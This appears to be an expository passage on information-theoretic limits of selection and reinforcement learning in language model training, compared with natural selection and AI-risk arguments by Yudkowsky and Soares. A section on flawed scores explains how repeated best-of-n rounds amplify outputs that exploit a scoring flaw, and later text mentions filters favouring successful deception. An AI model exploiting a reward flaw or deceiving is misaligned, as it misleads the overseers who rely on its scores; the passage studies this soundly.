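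Student models can also overfit their examples. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the gain on test problems came from the first round. On a set of 2,342 programming problems, a second round made test results worse.

In one of Chaudhry's control runs, GRPO with a coin toss as the reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%. Selection by coin toss has a shift of zero bits, so a perfect student would not have changed. This was a single run, and coin-toss rewards had improved some versions of OLMo-2 in experiments by Mao and colleagues. In both cases, the change came from the training process rather than the filter.

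#### Limited capacity

A student may be too small, or have the wrong structure, to represent the survivors' distribution. In the Hex experiments, a network trained on 100,000 of the expert's moves failed to predict the expert's choice 48% of the time. After training on three more batches of the same size, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, using a tiny fraction of the computation per move.

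These results show that a poor copy can perform as well as the original. Several moves in a position are often about equally good, so a network that prefers a different one from the original loses bits but still wins about as often. The results don't show whether the copy is poor because of a lack of capacity or a lack of data.

#### Loss of diversity

A clean filter makes every correct answer more likely, so it can't reduce the chance of solving a problem within k attempts (pass@k). If pass@k falls during training, the cause must be the way the student learns. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell during training while pass@1 rose.

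Training on a limited number of survivors reduces diversity, much as chance does in a small breeding population. If a student could only repeat the k survivors it was trained on, the probability that two of its outputs differ would fall by a fraction 1/k each round, or 10% with ten survivors per problem. Real students also produce new outputs, which slows the loss of diversity, but training can speed up the loss by concentrating on the most common solutions.

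To limit such drift, Singh and colleagues trained the original model in each round instead of continuing with the model from the previous round. The two approaches gave similar results on the programming problems used for training, but restarting from the original model did substantially better on a separate programming test.

#### A flawed score used repeatedly

The composition rule applies to errors in the score as much as to quality. In the earlier example, one output in 10,000 exploited a flaw and received the highest score. With perfect copying, five rounds of best-of-4 raise the share of such outputs to 10%, six to 34% and seven to 81%. Seven rounds take 28 samples per prompt, whereas reaching a similar share in one round takes more than 10,000. The number of samples needed for a large n limits reward hacking in ordinary best-of-n sampling, but repeated rounds remove that limit.

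A fixed bar is safer in this respect. If 1 output in 64 is correct and 1 in 640 is wrong but passes the check, 9% of the survivors are wrong after the first round. If the model copies the survivors perfectly, the share stays at 9% in later rounds.

Repetition can't correct the score's errors either. For a single prompt, Huang and colleagues proved that no method that chooses outputs by the flawed score can guarantee a shortfall in true quality below ¼ · √C · ε, where ε is the scorer's error and C is the coverage. At a pass rate of 1/64, C is 64 if the target is to produce only correct answers. An error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then leave a shortfall of at least 0.1, however many samples the method uses.

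Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, measured how errors build up over several rounds. They trained small models to add long numbers. To make each training example, they split a sum into blocks, had the model add each block, and joined the results. The joined answer is wrong whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. Models trained on all the examples first improved and then got worse. When Shin and colleagues removed the examples with such carries, the models kept improving.

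### Outputs that nobody filtered

The log2(1/p) bound limits the change in a model's answers only on prompts used in selection. Training also changes the model's answers to other prompts, which are most of what users ask. After training on MATH, Singh and colleagues' models also improved on GSM8K, which was not used in selection.

Models can also generalize by combining skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, using arrangements of operations that were new to them.

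Other experiments found narrower effects. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model whose earlier training included some two-part chains of subproblems learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar types of mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy.

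Shin and colleagues built longer problems out of shorter ones. One of their models learned to find a route through a single room on a grid. They joined its routes into longer ones, trained it on these, and added one room per round for twelve rounds. Choosing among the model's own attempts at the larger grids would have required some of them to succeed, and training directly on those attempts brought little or no improvement. Joining routes produces correct answers that the model would almost never write in a single attempt, much as recombination produces genotypes that no parent carried.

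Starting accuracy mattered a great deal. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms went on to solve 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. If errors in different rooms are independent, a route joined from 13 single rooms is correct 92% of the time for the first model and 5% for the second.

The method also left the model weak on cases where joining could not produce the right answer. Another task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining two shorter strings can create a run across the join that is longer than any run in either part. The joining rule gives the wrong answer for such a string, so the model could not learn to handle it from the joined examples. Overall accuracy was high, but it fell to nearly zero for runs three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

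## What the bound says when evolution is compared with model training

Writers on AI risk such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that evolution learns far more slowly than a model in training, because each round of selection gains only a few bits. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection could learn only "a handful of information-theoretic bits per generation" in human ancestors. They argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection stores in a thousand generations.

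The inference has three premises: bits measure the same quantity in evolution and in training, a generation corresponds to a training step, and more bits mean more capability. None of these premises holds in general, although the conclusion is right for some kinds of training.

### What one attempt reveals

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in existing text, and training corrects the prediction using the token that followed. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes a whole answer, called a rollout, and training uses only whether the answer passed.

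If the model's pass rate on a question is q, a label with the correct answer provides log2(1/q) bits. A pass-or-fail result provides the binary entropy h(q) on average, which is at most one bit.

| Pass rate q | Bits from the correct answer | Average bits from one pass-or-fail result | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 9.97 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 1/64 | 6.00 | 0.116 | 64 |
| 1/10 | 3.32 | 0.469 | 10 |
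| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.469 | 1.1 |

At a pass rate of 1/1000, a success carries 9.97 bits but takes 1,000 attempts on average. Each failure carries only 0.0014 bits, because failure is almost certain, and the average over all attempts is 0.011 bits. If a person or a stronger model supplies a correct solution, the model being trained gets the same 9.97 bits without the search.

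On average, a label provides at least as much information as a pass-or-fail check, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the result of the check. The last row seems to show the opposite because 0.15 bits is the value of the label only when the model's top answer is right. If the model's confidence is justified, that answer is wrong one time in ten, and the label then provides much more information.

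Pass-or-fail results give the most information when the pass rate is 1/2. This helps explain why game-playing programs learn well against copies of themselves, since an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 1/2.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token of text can provide at most about 16 bits, and provides about 3 once the model predicts most text fairly well. In reinforcement learning, the model gets at most one bit at the end of a long chain of reasoning, which takes more than 10,000 tokens, or a long agent task, which takes perhaps a million. The essay concludes that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for the same amount of computation. It adds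 that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less from either source.

Yueksel (2026) calculates in *Verification with Transfer* that finding the one correct answer among 2ᵏ equally likely ones with certainty takes up to 2ᵏ − 1 checks of whole answers. For a 20-bit answer this is 1,048,575 checks, whereas 20 yes-or-no questions would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining answers. Each well-chosen bit from another source, such as an easier related problem, halves the number of checks, so ten such bits reduce it to 1,023. Yueksel also notes that an accepted answer is worth more than the one bit the check provides, because the learner can submit it as the solution.

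### Several attempts at one problem

Further attempts at the same problem usually add less than one bit each. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and the model's K attempts give M different answers. Either one of the M answers is right or none is, so only M + 1 results are possible. The results carry at most log2(M + 1) bits about the correct answer, which is at most log2(K + 1).

Sixteen attempts can yield at most 4.09 bits, and only if all 17 possible results are equally likely. If the attempts cover 16 of 1,000 equally likely answers, the results carry 0.18 bits on average.

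Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an essay by the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues, estimates how much information a model can get from a set of mathematics problems. With about 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and one bit per attempt, the total is about 320,000 bits. One bit per attempt is generous, because if each problem has a single correct answer, 32 attempts carry at most log2(33), or 5.04 bits, per problem.

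Schulman and colleagues use the estimate to explain why reinforcement learning needs few adjustable parameters. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest standard add-on has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits in the estimate. In their experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well with this add-on as when it adjusted the whole model. When the models learned from large sets of example texts, small add-ons ran out of capacity and performed worse.

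### Why a longer gradient carries no more information

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the advantage of gradient descent by the size of the gradient, which has a component for each of billions or trillions of parameters. But the number of components doesn't determine how much the model can learn about the criterion. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update from one rollout is

update = (reward − baseline) × gradient of the rollout's log-probability.

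The baseline is a reference level, such as the average reward for the same prompt. The criterion affects only the rewards, not the gradient on the right, which depends on the current model and the text it generated. By the data processing inequality, the update can't carry more information about the criterion than the rollout and its reward do, which is at most one bit for a pass-or-fail check.

The gradient does help the model use that bit. It measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the rollout, so a single result can adjust all the parameters in a coordinated way. Natural selection has no such measurement and acts on a mutation only through the survival of its carriers.

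The same limit applies when a model trains on its own correct answers. It then has thousands of tokens to copy, but only the choice of which answers to keep depends on whether they are correct.

In pretraining, every token of text is a new label. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that pretraining has much more information capacity than selection, but that capacity comes from the labels, not the number of parameters.

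### Counting the same quantity on both sides

Training also applies many filters at once. According to Thinking Machines, each step in training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each question acts as a separate filter, and with pass-or-fail rewards the 512 results can carry at most 512 bits. The limit falls to 131 bits if each question has a single correct answer. An organism's number of offspring, by contrast, is a single result that combines the effects of hunger, disease and predators.

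However, a population contains many organisms. If half of a million organisms reproduce, the list of survivors can carry up to a million bits of choice. Which process seems faster depends on the quantity:

| Quantity | One generation of a million organisms, half of which reproduce | One training step with 16 answers to each of 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of choice | at most 1,000,000 | at most 512 |
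| Bits of shift | at most 1 per survivor | at most 4 per question |

The 4-bit figure assumes that the step keeps one answer in 16 and that the model then copies the survivors perfectly. A real step usually changes the model much less.

Comparing 1 bit per generation with 512 bits per training step takes one number from each row. Neither row measures evolution well by itself. Most of the million bits of choice never reach the genome, and the shift of one survivor leaves out what the rest of the population gains. The theorem of Hledík and colleagues covers the whole population and gives a limit of 600 bits per generation for human ancestors.

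By this measure, a generation and the reinforcement learning step have about the same ceiling. The ceiling for pretraining is much higher, since 200 tokens of text carry 600 bits at 3 bits per token.

### Labels and written feedback

The log2(1/p) bound doesn't apply to labels and written comments, because they don't select among candidates. A label works like the editor in the earlier example, who corrected wrong answers instead of discarding them. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the next word after "The sky is", the label "blue" provides 16.6 bits. A filter on the model's own guesses would need 100,000 of them on average to find the word.

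Between these extremes, a program can check each step of an answer. Twenty pass-or-fail checks can provide up to 20 bits, so the limit of one bit per rollout applies only when the answer gets a single check at the end. *STRIDE* (2026) goes further and gives the model written feedback on each step, on the grounds that a single score can't distinguish solutions that fail for different reasons.

In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare how much information scores and comments can carry. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A comment of 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to 17,600 bits, more than 5,000 times as many. They caution that these figures are channel capacities, and that a comment may contain far less useful information because language is repetitive and the feedback imperfect.

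In their experiments, one model either graded the answers of another or wrote general advice based on them. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, when the original version of the same model provided the feedback:

| Training | Score on held-out user requests | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 34.5% |
| With scores | 79.2 | 37.3% |
| With written advice | 80.0 | 40.0% |

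Written advice thus produced a little under twice the improvement that scores did. When the stronger model GPT-4o provided the feedback, scores did slightly better on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 38.2% against 37.4% for advice. Written advice has 5,000 times the channel capacity of scores, but using it made a modest difference to the results.

### Few bits aimed at the task

Bit counts can also mislead because some bits are far more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details that matter little for most tasks, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about success at the task.

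Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful update can be. They used a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K math problems:

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Training on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
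| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that training a model to copy worked solutions gives no indication of which features of the text matter, so the model uses up capacity on irrelevant detail. With rewards, the features that lead to success can be identified because they correlate with high scores over many attempts. The researchers point out that results might differ if the model itself wrote the worked solutions.

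The 208 bits adjust a model that had already learned most of what it needed, including how to do arithmetic, from text that may have included similar problems.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point about genomes in a comment on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Suppose a program grows partly at random and partly by fixed rules, and a programmer gets only K chances to set a bit. Far more than K bits of the finished program may serve a function, because the bits the programmer sets can steer how the rest develops without containing all the information in it.

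A few bits are enough only if the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does. Rewards alone could hardly teach a model English from random output, because it would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests that the shortage of bits mainly limits breadth. On this hypothesis, reinforcement learning can produce great skill at the tasks developers choose, while pretraining also improves abilities that nobody had in mind.

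Some problems have a proven minimum number of bits. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) analyses a model of repeated choice in which each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats, or 2.9 bits, of information about the unknown parameters. The proof uses the same relation as the ceiling on selection intensity in breeding. But having enough bits doesn't guarantee the reward. Yueksel notes that two sources with the same amount of information can differ greatly in usefulness, and that no single number ranks sources for every task.

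### What a generation corresponds to

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky says the difference between evolution and gradient descent is "about the size of the information bottleneck". The human genome holds 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky supposes that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion synapses.

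This is a limit on storage, and it depends on two rough guesses. The log2(1/p) bound limits the change in one round of selection. Neither limit follows from the other, since a small genome could in principle change faster than a large one.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of the conversation dispute the comparison itself. They compare evolution to the work of AI researchers who design new networks and training methods, and compare training to what an animal learns during its life. The researcher Steven Byrnes similarly says, in a reply to the online question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He adds that others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

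*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* estimates how much learning the usual comparison leaves out. If a brain makes two adjustments per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in one generation. In most animals, these adjustments are lost at death, and only the change in the gene pool remains. Human culture preserves some of them. The essay calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

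The "sharp left turn" in the title is a predicted sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with. People who expect one often cite the rapid rise of human civilization after a long period of slow evolution. The essay argues that humans advanced rapidly because culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost at death, and that AI developers have no loss of that size left to remove. It leaves open the possibility of rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research.

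If a generation corresponds to a new network design, bits per generation shouldn't be compared with bits per training step. The log2(1/p) bound applies to the births and deaths of organisms, and doesn't limit what their brains learn.

### Opposite conclusions about AI risk

Yudkowsky and Soares cite George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) for the limit on evolution. The log2(1/p) bound supports "a handful of bits" as a limit on one survivor's shift in one generation, but not on what a sexual species accumulates, because of recombination.

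Yudkowsky and Soares also infer from the difference in bandwidth that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. They call this a wild guess, and add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that even training in an environment like that of early humans would not give an AI system human values. A small genome favours simple solutions, and genes that make people truly care about their friends are simpler than a complete guide to when deception is useful. Gradient descent can store a vast number of patterns in a model, so it has less need for such shortcuts.

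*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats the same difference as a reason for hope. It compares training to dog breeding, because developers, like breeders, decide which behaviour to reward. But breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. The essay argues that this finer control makes it easier to teach a model complex concepts, such as what is good for people, and to connect them to its behaviour.

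The log2(1/p) bound can't settle this disagreement, because it is the same whether a filter favours honesty or successful deception.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a different argument about risk, that a designer would have to provide impractically many bits of information about an AI system's goals to make it behave safely. If people express their goals by choosing between pairs of answers, each choice provides at most one bit, so conveying a million bits takes at least a million choices. The bound supports that step, but a separate argument is needed for how many bits safety requires.
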